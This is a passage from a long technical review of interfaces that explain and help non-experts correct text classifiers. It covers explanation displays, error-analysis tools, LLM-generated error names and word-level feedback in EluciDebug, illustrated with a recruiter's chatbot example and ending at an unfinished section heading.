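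However, when the assistant was wrong, the wrong section had the strongest support, and some others had only placeholder text. People who saw arguments for several sections still resisted the error more often than those who saw a single suggestion. But their display also had no section selected in advance, which may have helped just as much. A recruiter's interface could easily hide the classifier's choice at first and show a reason for Salary next to a reason for Internships. A moderator with 18 seconds could use this only for difficult posts and appeals.

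*ComplLLM* (2026) tested short written cues about evidence that an earlier judgement might have missed. In its experiment, 232 people decided whether conversations with a language model were toxic, and the majority view of a large group of raters counted as the right answer. Participants always saw the judgement of one smaller group of raters. With only that judgement, they were right 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing. Adding a strong model's prediction did not help (48.2%), but adding the cues raised accuracy to 60.9%. Cues chosen by another method gave only 48.0%, so the content of the cues mattered more than the fact that they were in words.

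Even 60.9% is low for a choice between two answers. The cues also directed readers to evidence they could check in the conversation, rather than explaining a classifier's decision or arguing for a label.

An explanation that argues for an answer can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied how 308 people used a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. For a moderator, the closest thing to a source is the exact sentence of the policy, which the interface could show beside the reason.

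### Conversations and step-by-step displays

An operator who sees an odd explanation may want to ask a follow-up question. A conversational interface allows this, but the operator has to know what to ask, and the program has to interpret the question correctly. *INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that matches a typed question to a command, runs the command and puts the result into a prepared answer. A user can ask which words were most important, how to change the prediction or what mistakes the classifier makes. The screen also offers ready-made questions that the user can edit.

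The best version turned 79% to 84% of participants' questions into exactly the right command. For the rest, users could get an answer to a question they had not asked. Current language models would probably make fewer of these errors, but the interface should still restate its interpretation of the question.

Ten students of computer science and computational linguistics rated the answers. They rated lists of the classifier's mistakes helpful 69% of the time, written reasons 63%, and word scores 42%. Edited texts meant to change the label came last, at 27%, because the program often failed to produce one that did.

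In a second test, six people used the conversations to predict labels they had not seen. They were right 95% of the time when the conversation included written reasons, 91% with word scores and 85% with edited texts. They usually needed about four turns, which suggests that one explanation was seldom enough.

These figures are weak evidence about operators, because four of the six people had co-written the paper and the other two were students from the first test. The result for written reasons is also hard to interpret. In the basic version, a separate language model received the text and the classifier's label, then wrote a justification. If the justification mentions insults, people can guess that the label was "offensive" without understanding the classifier, which may have chosen that label for some other reason.

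With a step-by-step display, operators don't need to think of questions. *ChatrEx* (Khurana, Alamzadeh and Chilana, 2021) presents two such displays for a chatbot that helps people use spreadsheets. When the chatbot can't carry out a request, the user can ask for an explanation and click through it. The explanation marks in green what the chatbot recognised and in red where it failed, then shows similar requests or functions with a match percentage. One design puts these steps in the chat window, and the other points to the relevant parts of the spreadsheet.

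Fourteen people, most with little or no experience of machine learning, tried both designs, as well as a display that only highlighted keywords and a chatbot that gave no explanations.

| People out of 14 who said that the display | Steps in the chat | Steps on the spreadsheet | Highlighted keywords | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was useful | 11 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| helped them see why the request failed | 13 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
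| helped them decide what to do next | 9 | 11 | 4 | 4 |

With highlighted keywords, people could often see where the problem was but had to guess the cause. The step-by-step designs also suggested alternatives, so part of their advantage may come from that extra information rather than the steps. The failures were simulated, and the participants were using a chatbot rather than maintaining one. The figures measure what people thought of the displays, not whether they recovered from real failures.

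The recruiter could use a similar display when the chatbot forwards a question it could not answer. It might show the words the classifier recognised, then the scores for Salary and Internships, then a past question from each category. The recruiter would see whether the question was close to both categories or to neither. These two cases call for different corrections.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversation with a dashboard of explanations. People who used the conversation understood the system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on the system too much. Using a large language model to run the conversation made this overreliance worse. A fluent answer can hide the difference between a calculated result and a guess, so a conversational interface should show the altered text or the scores behind each answer.

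### One question in three displays

The recruiter's interface might show the question "How much do you pay an intern per month?" in any of the following ways. The word-counting classifier put the question under Salary with a probability of 52%. The coloured words come from the classifier's scores, but a language model later added the tags and the sentence.

| Display | What the recruiter sees |
|---|---|
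| Coloured words | "Pay" in dark blue for Salary, "intern" in slightly darker orange for Internships, and "month" in very pale blue |
| Tagged phrases | "How much" tagged as *amount*, "pay" as *earnings* and "an intern" as *type of job* |
| A sentence | "This question asks how much an intern earns, so it belongs under Salary." |

The label depends on "month", but the recruiter could conclude from the coloured words that it was irrelevant. The recruiter might also think that the classifier was wrong, because the darkest word is orange and its box is twice as wide as the one for "pay". Bars would remove the misleading difference in width, but the bar for "month" would still be very short.

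The classifier gives "how" and "much" no weight, and it counts "pay" towards Salary whoever does the paying. It therefore assigns "Do I have to pay to apply?" to Salary too, with a probability of 69%, higher than for the question about interns' pay. The tags could mislead the recruiter into thinking that the classifier detects questions about amounts and distinguishes who is paying whom.

The sentence makes a close decision sound certain. It would fit "How much do you pay an intern?" just as well, yet the classifier puts that question under Internships. The language model could write an equally convincing sentence for that label by pointing out that the question mentions an intern. If the interface printed the 52%, the shorter question and its label under the sentence, the recruiter could see how easily the answer could change.

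## Finding patterns of error across many texts

After finding that the classifier puts "Do I have to pay to apply?" under Salary, the recruiter needs to know how many other questions it misclassifies for the same reason. Visual analytics, the use of interactive charts to explore data, is a quicker way to find out than reading explanations one at a time. The operator starts with an overview of all the texts, selects a group that seems to contain many errors and reads some of it. The operator then identifies a likely cause and checks it on other texts.

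People often look for patterns in a model's errors without checking whether the same patterns appear in texts it got right. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) reviewed ten research papers that had sorted language models' errors by hand. The samples contained 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total, and no texts that the model had got right.

### What each display shows

The recruiter's table, which compared the right labels for 200 past questions with the classifier's, is a confusion matrix. One of its cells holds the five Internships questions that went to Salary. A matrix for two labels has four cells, but one for 200 labels has 40,000, of which 39,800 are for errors. Even 1,000 mistakes would leave at least 97% of those error cells empty. For a large question bank, a list of the most frequently confused pairs is easier to use. The interface can also total the questions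 wrongly given each label, which shows when one label is taking a few questions from each of many others.

A cell contains only a number, so the operator should be able to click on it and read the texts it counts. *Boxer* (Gleicher, Barve and colleagues, 2020) makes every cell of a matrix and every bar of a chart a clickable set of items. Users can select two sets at once, and the other cells and bars show how much they overlap with each. A recruiter could select the five Internships questions that the classifier put under Salary, then all questions longer than 20 words, and see whether the mistakes are mostly long questions.

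Sorting texts by the classifier's confidence separates borderline mistakes from confident ones. Confident mistakes deserve attention first, because they suggest that the classifier has learned something wrong or that a person chose the wrong label. But sorting this way also scatters mistakes that have the same cause. And if nobody has checked the labels, a confident mistake looks the same as a confident correct answer.

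A map of embeddings can group texts that the classifier gets wrong in similar ways, even when those texts share no words. Distances on these maps can mislead, so the operator needs a way to check whether a group contains more errors than the rest. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a map linked to a table of scores. When the user selects dots on the map, the table shows the classifier's accuracy on those texts alone.

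### Grouping texts by their explanations

Two items can look different and still get their label for the same reason. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that removes the feature that affects an item's score most, then the next, until the label changes. The program treats the removed features as the item's explanation and groups items that have the same explanation.

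The user works through three screens. The first shows how the scores are distributed and how many decisions were right. Selecting some of the items opens the second, which lists groups with each group's explanation, size and number of errors. Opening a group shows which features each item has, starting with the features that best separate the different outcomes.

Krause and colleagues tried this on hospital records rather than text. A neural network predicted from emergency patients' medicines whether the hospital would admit them. The most common explanation for its predictions was sodium chloride, the salt solution in a drip. Of the 313 patients with that explanation, 99 (32%) had been admitted, compared with 28% of all patients. The network was therefore basing decisions on a very weak predictor of admission.

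The model's predictions were also unreliable for patients who had received a liquid that makes organs show up on scans. Whether those patients were admitted depended on the scan results, which the data did not include, so better training could not have fixed these errors. When the team added diagnoses to a larger set of records, a standard performance score rose from 0.68 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But doctors make the final diagnosis at about the time they decide on admission, so the prediction came too late to help, and the team concluded that the lower-scoring model was more useful.

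Reaching that conclusion took knowledge of hospitals, and a recruiter could contribute similar knowledge of job-seekers' questions. However, the method handles only two labels, and calculating the explanations can take hours. The doctor and the machine-learning expert who tried it also co-wrote the paper.

### Following words through a network

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, present DeepNLPVis, a tool for neural networks that classify text. The user goes from the whole collection to a single text:

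1. A confusion matrix shows which labels the network confuses, and the user picks two.
2. A chart arranges the texts by score and similarity. Crosses mark the mistakes, and the most important words appear beside them.
3. The user selects some mistakes and sees how much each word contributed at each layer of the network.
4. For a single text, every word becomes a line running through the layers. Thick lines mark words that matter more, and the colour shows which label they favour. Lines move together where the network combines words into a phrase.

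The program calculates a line's thickness by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the word at that layer and measuring how much the final score changes.

One expert used the tool on a network that sorted news stories. The network most often confused business with science and technology, and many of the misclassified business stories were about technology companies. In a story about Google's initial public offering, the network treated "Google" as a technology word at every layer, even though "IPO" was right next to it. In film reviews, the expert found that "dvd" counted as negative. The word appeared in 39 negative training reviews and only 14 positive ones.

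Someone with no training in machine learning could recognise both faults from the words alone. The lines through the layers are harder to use and become cluttered in texts of several hundred words. Two experts carried out the case studies, and five gave interviews. They needed about 25 minutes to learn the tool, even though they had helped decide what it should do.

### Telling many similar labels apart

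*Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues, 2024) presents SemLa, which was designed for classifiers with many similar labels, like those in most recruitment chatbots. One example has 3,080 questions from bank customers and 77 labels. The classifier's most frequent confusion was putting requests for a spare card under a label for the charge on topping up an account by card, and this occurred only three times.

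To find out why, the researchers clicked on the pair and looked at a map of its questions. SemLa prints words on the map where they are concentrated, and "card" appeared in the area the two labels shared. The researchers then compared all the questions the classifier had put under the top-up label with those that belonged there. "Card" was more common in the first set, and "top" and "up" were less common. They concluded the classifier relied too much on "card".

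That is a reasonable hypothesis, but word counts cannot prove it. Replacing "card" in the three questions and running the classifier again would be a better test.

Sometimes the texts a classifier confuses share an idea instead of a word. In Larson and colleagues' collection of requests to an assistant, a classifier confused questions about vaccines with requests to cancel a reservation. The misclassified questions all mentioned Cuba. None of the cancellation requests mentioned Cuba, but many of them named other countries. SemLa made the connection visible by grouping words into concepts such as "a country".

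Six specialists in language processing helped develop and evaluate SemLa over about a year. They rated it very highly, but two wanted step-by-step guidance for common tasks, which a non-expert such as a recruiter would need even more.

### Defining a group and testing the cause

In Errudite, a tool by Wu and colleagues, users write a query that defines a group of texts exactly. The query finds every matching text, including those the model got right. Users can then rewrite the texts in the group to test whether a suspected cause of the model's errors is real.

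Errudite was demonstrated on a model that answered questions about a paragraph of text. When asked who had created a piece of music, the model might name another person mentioned in the paragraph. Four of the ten people who tested Errudite independently suspected that the model was prone to being distracted in this way. A query found 192 such errors, 5.7% of the total, which seemed to support their suspicion.

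Including the correct answers in the analysis changed the conclusion. The model was right 68% of the time overall, and 80% of the time when the answer was a name, date or similar item. It was still right 79% of the time when the paragraph also contained a possible distraction, so distractions made almost no difference to its accuracy.

To test whether distractions had caused the 192 errors, the researchers replaced each wrong answer in the paragraph with a meaningless symbol. The model then answered 91 of the questions correctly, gave a different wrong answer to 56, and picked the symbol for 45. Distractions had therefore caused about half of these errors, even though the model usually answered correctly despite them.

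Exact definitions matter because people read the same description differently. The ten testers tried to recreate a published group of errors in which the answer started or ended in slightly the wrong place. They were very confident that they had succeeded (4.8 out of 5), but the groups they produced contained anywhere from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. Two recruiters who agree that the chatbot "gets intern money questions wrong" may likewise be thinking of different questions. Saving the search or the list of questions would let them see the difference.

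Errudite's queries resemble computer code, and its ten testers had all built models of the kind they were analysing. The Language Interpretability Tool has a simpler search. In their own demonstration, Tenney and colleagues searched film reviews for "not" and found 56, all classified correctly. They then edited one of the negative reviews, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie". When they removed "not", the classifier rated the review strongly positive. When they instead replaced "ultimate" with "worst", it rated the review mildly positive. A recruiter could learn to search for a word, check the accuracy and edit an example, but Tenney and colleagues did not test the tool with users.

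A program can also search for groups with high error rates, as *iSEA* (2022) does, so the operator doesn't need a query language. But a program that tries many groups will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a classifier is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are random. Among 100 groups of ten texts, about seven would contain three or more errors. The operator should check any group found this way on new texts before changing the classifier.

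### What would have to change for operators

Specialists did most of the testing, and mostly gave opinions in interviews.

| Tool | What the classifier or model did | Who tried the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues | Predicted hospital admissions | A doctor and a machine-learning expert, both co-authors |
| DeepNLPVis | Labelled film reviews and news | Five experts in language processing |
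| SemLa | Labelled customers' questions and other texts | Six experts in language processing |
| Errudite | Answered questions about a paragraph | Ten people who had built such models |

The doctor comes closest to an operator. None of these tests shows whether a recruiter could find a real fault without help.

A version for operators should leave out the network's layers and open with a short list of problems, perhaps only the two or three worst topics. Clicking on a problem should show the misclassified texts beside ones the classifier got right. Errudite suggests queries when the user selects a phrase, and an interface could show those suggestions in ordinary language. Operators also need help checking labels, because these tools all compare the classifier's output with labels that somebody has already decided are right.

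*CUVE* (Kuppusami, Wang and Nacenta, 2026) lets people build and inspect a classifier without writing code. The user designs a small picture in which, for example, the size of a circle depends on one column of a spreadsheet. The program draws a picture for every row and trains an image classifier on these pictures. The user can then put the correctly and wrongly classified pictures side by side and look for differences.

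Kuppusami and colleagues tried this on tables of data, not text. To use it for job-seekers' questions, someone would first have to turn each question into columns, such as its length or whether it contains "pay". The pictures would show only those columns, so the recruiter would not see the rest of the wording.

Sixteen people compared CUVE with ready-made Python code. All knew at least basic Python, including the eight who had never built a classifier. Those eight rated CUVE 16.3 points higher than the Python code on a 100-point usability scale, yet six of them preferred Python, which is hard to reconcile with the ratings. The study is too small and its participants too technical to show that CUVE would suit operators.

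### Letting a language model name the errors

A group of errors is easier to discuss once it has a name. *SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) finds groups of texts with many errors and uses a language model to name each group. Newer tools also use a language model to identify what went wrong. *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) has one model criticise another's answers, then sorts the criticisms into recurring problems. A dashboard shows how common each problem is and lets the user open the examples.

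Twelve AI practitioners and researchers rated this tool 4.33 out of 5 for usefulness and 3.83 for trustworthiness. Some found the descriptions vague, and one list included both "Lacks completeness and necessary details" and "Lacks specificity in technical details", which are hard to tell apart. The tool analyses written answers, but the same method could be used to criticise labels.

In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) compared language models' diagnoses with people's for 297 faulty answers. The strongest models identified the same problem as people did about two-thirds of the time. Current models may do better, but a correct diagnosis can still have an unhelpful name. When a model replied in English instead of Russian, a person described the error that way, but GPT-4o called it "Language Preservation Failure", which gives an operator much less information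 about what to fix.

People usually approve of the names when they see them next to examples. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), reviewers saw up to ten posts from each group and rated the names 4.58 out of 5 on average. In *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026), people agreed about 90% of the time with the theme that a language model had chosen for a Bluesky post.

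But a name can fit a neighbouring group as well as its own. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) reports a stricter test, in which a language model read descriptions of 64 groups and had to place new texts in the right one. It succeeded 56% of the time, compared with the 1.6% expected from guessing. An operator who relied on the descriptions alone might still often look in the wrong group. Some of the failures may have come from overlapping groups.

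An interface could let operators run small tests on the groups. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025), people saw what a group contained and picked its name from four options. Two annotators chose the same name for 38 of 50 groups. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an "intruder test", which shows four examples from one group and one from another. If the recruiter cannot spot the odd one out, the group probably has no clear theme.

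A name that passes these tests may still misdescribe the errors. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) studied groups of misclassified images and found that people drew different conclusions from the same group. A description could also fit most of the images in a group even though the classifier got other images of that kind right. So if a language model names a group "Interns' expenses", the interface should find all the questions about interns' expenses and show how many the classifier got right.

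### Why Salary attracts questions about internships

The recruiter can use several of these methods to investigate the five Internships questions that the classifier put under Salary. Suppose the classifier is the one that counts only "pay", "intern", "month" and "apply". Clicking their cell in the confusion matrix brings up the five questions.

| Question | Words that count | Probability of Salary |
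|---|---|---|
| Do I pay rent every month? | pay, month | 82% |
| Do I pay for my own travel? | pay | 79% |
| Do I pay for the training? | pay | 79% |
| Do I have to pay to apply? | pay, apply | 69% |
| Does an intern pay for housing each month? | pay, intern, month | 52% |

These questions would be far apart in a long list sorted by confidence. Krause and colleagues' method would group four of them together, because removing "pay" is enough to take them out of Salary. The question about rent would be in another group, since the classifier would still label it Salary because of "month".

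Suppose 40 of the 50 questions under Salary contain "pay", including the five placed there by mistake. The other 35 are there correctly, so the word alone doesn't explain the errors. The five mistakes differ in that the job-seeker or intern is the one paying. Searching all 200 questions for "I pay", "I have to pay" and "does an intern pay" finds seven, including the five mistakes. The other two, about an intern paying for travel and for insurance, went to Internships with a Salary probability of 47%.

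To test whether "pay" is the cause, the recruiter rewrites the five questions without it. The questions about applying and housing move to Internships, with Salary probabilities of 38% and 23%. For the questions about travel and training, the Salary probability falls to 50% because they have no words left that the classifier counts. The question about rent stays under Salary at 55% because it contains "month", so that error has a second cause.

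Lowering the weight of "pay" would not enable the classifier to distinguish who is paying, and it could move some of the 35 correctly classified questions out of Salary.

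## Correcting a classifier built on word weights

The recruiter now knows that "Do I have to pay to apply?" goes to Salary because the classifier counts "pay" towards Salary no matter who is paying. The recruiter can correct the classifier in two ways. With label feedback, the recruiter gives the right label for the whole question, and the classifier adjusts its own word weights. With feature feedback, the recruiter says which words should count, and how much.

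Operators can give label feedback without understanding the classifier, but it can be slow to fix a particular fault. Wong, Oberst and colleagues (2011), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, point out that if a classifier gets a rare kind of text wrong, the operator may wait a long time for enough examples to label. They also cite earlier research in which marking a word as important took about a fifth as long as labeling a document.

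Operators can give feature feedback only if they can see the words. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) proposed a display that shows the words and other evidence behind a decision and lets the operator correct the classifier by editing that evidence.

### Editing the explanation

In their 2015 paper on the message-sorting program EluciDebug, Kulesza and colleagues say that explanations should be sound and complete without overwhelming people. These aims conflict when a classifier uses thousands of words, so EluciDebug starts with only the ten that best separate the two folders in the training messages. That is few enough for the screen to list every word that affects a decision. The researchers had found in tests that using up to 50 words did not improve F1.

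They also set out four principles for corrections:

- **People can act on the explanation.** Each word in the list has two bars, one for each folder. Dragging a bar up makes the word stronger evidence for that folder. People can also add and remove words.
- **People can reverse any change.** An undo button has no limit on the number of steps, so it is safe to experiment.
- **The program always honours a correction.** Research on thermostats that learn from their owners found that people stopped giving feedback when the device seemed to ignore it.
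- **Small effects are visible.** Green and red arrows show which confidence scores and folder totals have risen or fallen. A grey background marks each message whose predicted folder has just changed.

EluciDebug doesn't fully follow the first principle. Users can't edit the panel that explains a single message, so a person who spots a bad word there has to find it again in the full list.

### Storing a correction as extra occurrences

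EluciDebug stores these changes in the smoothing term of the naive Bayes formula, the 1 that the classifier adds to each word's count. Raising that number from 1 to 5 has the same effect on the word's probability as finding the word four more times in that folder's training messages.

A fixed smoothing term would matter less as training messages accumulated. Four extra occurrences of "pay" make a big difference when the word has appeared eight times under Salary, but very little when it has appeared 800 times. EluciDebug therefore increases the smoothing term in proportion to the real count. If the recruiter set it to 5 when "pay" had appeared eight times, it would be 50 after 80 appearances. As a result, new labels don't gradually weaken the recruiter's correction, even if it was a bad one.

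### Four attempts to correct the chatbot

The four-word classifier puts "How much do you pay an intern per month?" under Salary with a probability of only 52%. To get a higher probability, the recruiter might start by dragging up the Salary bar for "pay", which raises the smoothing term from 1 to 5. The total for Salary then rises from 18 to 22, because it includes the smoothing terms for all four words.

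| Word | Under Salary before | Under Salary after | Ratio in favour of Salary before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 9/18 | 13/22 | 3.67 | 4.33 |
| intern | 2/18 | 2/22 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| month | 5/18 | 5/22 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| All three | | | 1.10 | 0.87 |

The probability of Salary is now 0.87/(1 + 0.87), or 46%, so the question moves to Internships. "Pay" has become stronger evidence for Salary, as the recruiter intended. But the probabilities of all the words under a label have to add up to 1, so "intern" and "month" became less likely under Salary, and together they lost more than "pay" gained.

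No smaller increase would have worked either. When a question contains three counted words once each, strengthening one of them helps only until it accounts for a third of its label's total, and "pay" already accounts for half. A recruiter can't be expected to know this, and the bars don't show it.

Suppose the recruiter undoes that change and removes "intern" from the classifier instead. The Salary total becomes 13 + 3 = 16 and the Internships total becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The ratio for "pay" is (9/16)/(3/12) = 2.25 and the ratio for "month" is (5/16)/(5/12) = 0.75. Multiplying them gives 1.69, so the probability of Salary rises to 63%.

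Deleting "intern" only from the question would have raised it to 82%. The result differs because removing the word from the classifier also changes each category's word total. Internships loses nine occurrences and Salary only one, so the remaining words become much more likely under Internships.

The removal also affects "Can I apply as an intern?", which belongs under Internships. Before the removal, the ratios for "apply" and "intern" were 0.61 and 0.24. Their product is 0.15, which gives a confidence of 1/(1 + 0.15), or 87%, in Internships. After the removal, only "apply" counts. Its ratio is now (2/16)/(4/12) = 0.375, so the confidence falls to 73%.

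The recruiter could also undo the removal and label the question about interns' monthly pay as Salary. This adds one to the Salary counts for "pay", "intern" and "month", giving probabilities of 10/21, 3/21 and 6/21. The odds of Salary rise from 1.10 to 1.38, which is a probability of 58%. If each label had ten training questions before, Salary now has eleven, which multiplies the odds by 11/10 and brings them to 1.52, a probability of 60%.

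None of these changes lets the classifier distinguish an employer paying from an intern paying, but adding a phrase as a feature could. Suppose "you pay" appears in six Salary training questions and no Internships ones, and the recruiter adds it as a fifth feature. The table compares all four corrections, each applied separately to the original classifier.

| Probability of Salary | How much do you pay an intern per month? | Can I apply as an intern? | Does an intern pay for travel? | Do I have to pay to apply? |
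|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | Salary | Internships | Internships | Internships |
| No correction | 52% | 13% | 47% | 69% |
| Strengthen "pay" | 46% | 9% | 46% | 68% |
| Remove "intern" | 63% | 27% | 69% | 46% |
| Label the first question | 60% | 15% | 55% | 67% |
| Add "you pay" | 75% | 8% | 34% | 56% |

Removing "intern" corrects the classification of the question about paying to apply, but makes the classifier misclassify the one about an intern paying for travel. Label feedback causes the same error. Only the phrase moves all four probabilities in the right direction, although the last question's probability is still on the wrong side of 50%.

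People seem to think of such phrases without prompting. Before building a program, Kulesza and colleagues gave nine students printed transcripts with labels, some of which were wrong, and asked how a computer should have chosen the labels. The students mentioned combinations of words more often than single words. EluciDebug's features are single words, but AutoCoder, the program based on this exercise, lets people select a phrase, or words from neighbouring passages.

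Another remedy, from Wong and colleagues, uses feature feedback to decide which training texts matter most for each new text, rather than storing it in the word probabilities. If the recruiter links "pay" to Salary, the Salary training questions get more weight whenever a new question contains "pay". The classifier then fits mainly to the training questions with the most weight. When ordinary people chose the words, this method made better use of their choices than the other methods compared, and poor choices harmed it less.

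### Words against labels in a 30-minute experiment

The 2015 paper also reports an experiment that compared EluciDebug with label feedback alone. None of the 77 participants had programming experience beyond an introductory course. They sorted messages from two online discussion groups, one about hockey and one about baseball. The classifier started with five labelled messages in each folder, and another 1,185 messages were unsorted.

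Forty people used the full program. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, where they could only put messages in folders. After a short tutorial and three minutes of practice on other topics, everyone had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

| Average per person | Explanations and word controls | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
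| Words added | 34.5 | – |
| Words removed | 8.2 | – |
| Changes to a word's importance | 18.3 | – |
| F1 of the classifier they used | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words as features | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The people with word controls made better classifiers with fewer actions. Each action raised F1 by 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.16 in the labels-only group. However, the labels-only classifiers could use only ten words, which the program chose again after each new label. The people with word controls could add as many words as they liked and finished with about 36 on average. Part of their advantage may have come from not having the ten-word limit.

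After the experiment, the researchers retrained everyone's classifier using all the words in the messages each person had labelled. The labels-only group's classifiers then scored 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the group that had also edited words. The retraining ignored those edits, so the difference mainly reflects the labels-only group having almost four times as many labels. When the researchers compared people after equal numbers of actions, the labels-only group was never ahead.

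The group with word controls reached an F1 of 0.85 after spending half an hour choosing and adjusting words. A classifier trained on the same group's labels, with all words as features and no editing, scored slightly higher, at 0.87.

A recruiter with hundreds of past questions is therefore better off starting by labelling them and using all the words. However, short messages about two familiar sports are quick to label, at about one every ten seconds (182 in half an hour). Feature feedback makes more sense when examples are scarce, as with a new category, or when one identifiable word is causing errors.

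An interface that offers both word controls and labelling should encourage people to keep labelling. Three people with word controls labelled no messages, whereas everyone in the other group labelled at least 56.

### What people learned about the classifier

The experiment also tested participants' mental models of the classifier, meaning how they thought it worked. Participants read three short messages about swimming and tennis and learned that a classifier had been trained on only these. They then predicted which folder it would put each of 12 new messages in and explained why. The researchers scored only the explanations, because people could guess the folder, and gave each one up to two points.

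The classifier sorted each new message by one kind of evidence. Some messages contained an obvious word, such as the name of a sport. Others contained a subtle word, one unrelated to either sport that happened to appear in the training messages. The classifier sorted the rest by how many training messages each folder had.

| Average score | Maximum | Explanations and word controls | Labels only |
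|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious words | 8 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Subtle words | 8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Folder sizes | 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Total | 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People who had seen explanations scored 52% higher overall, and about three-quarters of the difference came from subtle words. An operator most needs to notice these words, since "Posting" and "Host" were such words in Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier of religious posts. But the group with explanations also had a list of the new classifier's important words during the test, so their score shows that they could use such a list, not necessarily that they would have looked for subtle words without one.

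The explanation of folder sizes largely failed. EluciDebug showed a bar chart of them with every decision, yet most people in both groups got none of the test questions about folder sizes right. A recruiter who labels 50 Salary questions in one sitting could therefore make the classifier favour Salary for borderline questions without understanding why.

People with better mental models tended to build better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Those with the full program also rated it slightly more helpful (4.8 against 4.3 out of 6) and did not report a heavier workload. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) found that correcting a system reduced people's trust in it in an image task, but not when they adjusted the relevant words for a text classifier.

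### Getting stuck on which word to change

An earlier program's classifier used about 6,000 words instead of a short list. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes a study of this program in which 22 students with no computer science background worked in pairs so that they would talk through their reasoning. They had 40 minutes to sort 50 emails from the energy company Enron into five folders. The classifier didn't learn from emails they moved by hand, so they could improve it only by changing the importance of words.

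Each pair got stuck an average of 29 times and filed only about 16 emails. They got stuck as often at the end as at the beginning, so practice did not help much. In 40% of cases, they could not decide which word or message to work on. One pair considered "interview", "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" in turn, and rejected most of them because they could also belong in another folder.

Another 28% of the difficulties concerned how a change affected other emails. One common cause was that emails tended to move into the fullest folder, so a pair that concentrated on filling one folder would suddenly see dozens of unrelated emails appear there. In 12% of cases, people had chosen a word but did not know whether to drag its bar up or down, or how far.

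The most common requests, 42% of the total, were for specific advice. Participants wanted to know which words to change, by how much, and what would happen if they did. The program had general written explanations of how it classified messages, but participants complained that the text was the same for every email.

A program can meet part of the request by calculating how much each word's weight would have to change to change the label, and hiding words that could not change it. But many changes would correct the label on any one email, and this calculation does not show which of them will work best on future emails. Real operators may also find the task easier than the students in the study did, because the students were sorting strangers' emails, whereas a recruiter knows what job-seekers ask about.

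Showing more information about the classifier does not reliably solve the problem. In the 2010 study, 74 people used versions of AutoCoder to label passages in transcripts. Every version showed the main reasons for a label, let people suggest words or phrases, and marked labels that had just changed. Some versions added detail about the classifier's rules, including words whose absence had affected a decision. Some added information about its results, with a pie chart of its confidence in each label and a bar comparing how often the person and the program had used each label.

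The researchers compared each person's classifier with one trained on the same labels but without the suggested words. The suggested words improved the classifier only for people who had the extra information about results but not the extra rules. Those classifiers' F1 rose by an average of 18%, though individual changes ranged from a 33% fall to a 204% rise. Classifiers from people who had both showed no clear improvement.

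Many people found the explanations about absent words confusing. The information about results also affected how some participants chose labels. One followed the pie chart when unsure of the right label, so the classifier was learning from its own guesses. Another felt driven to even out the bar and began to favour the less common label. Operators should see how often each label occurs, but the interface should make clear that the labels need not be equally common.

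### Words that look wrong but are useful

People in the 2015 experiment removed an average of 7.4 of EluciDebug's ten original words. The classifier had only ten training messages, so many of those words were probably there by chance. But in a classifier with plenty of training data, a strange word may be there for a good reason.

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied words that predict an unexpected sentiment in Amazon reviews. "Problems" predicts a positive review because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" predicts a negative review of a car part because buyers mostly mention fit when the part did not fit. Each classifier was trained on 200,000 reviews, and removing any of the words in the main test would have made it significantly less accurate.

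The researchers showed each of 300 people four of these words. For each word, people judged whether it pointed to a positive or negative review, and whether the classifier should treat it as strong evidence. Without help, they got both answers right 25% of the time, no better than guessing. Seeing how many positive and negative reviews contained the word improved their answers, but they did not find the numbers alone helpful or trustworthy. They did best when they also saw examples or common phrases containing the word.

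Every word in the test was one the classifier should have used, so help that persuaded people to keep all the words would have scored perfectly. The test does not show whether the same display would help someone recognise a misleading word like "Posting", which had equally impressive counts. Examples would probably help more with such a word, because a reader could see that it always came from a header.

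The recruiter should read some questions containing a word before removing it. "Month" may look irrelevant to salary, but it can appear in "How much per month?" as well as "Which month does it start?". If the questions use the word in two different ways, adding a phrase is safer than removing the word.

### Improving the score on the screen but not the classifier

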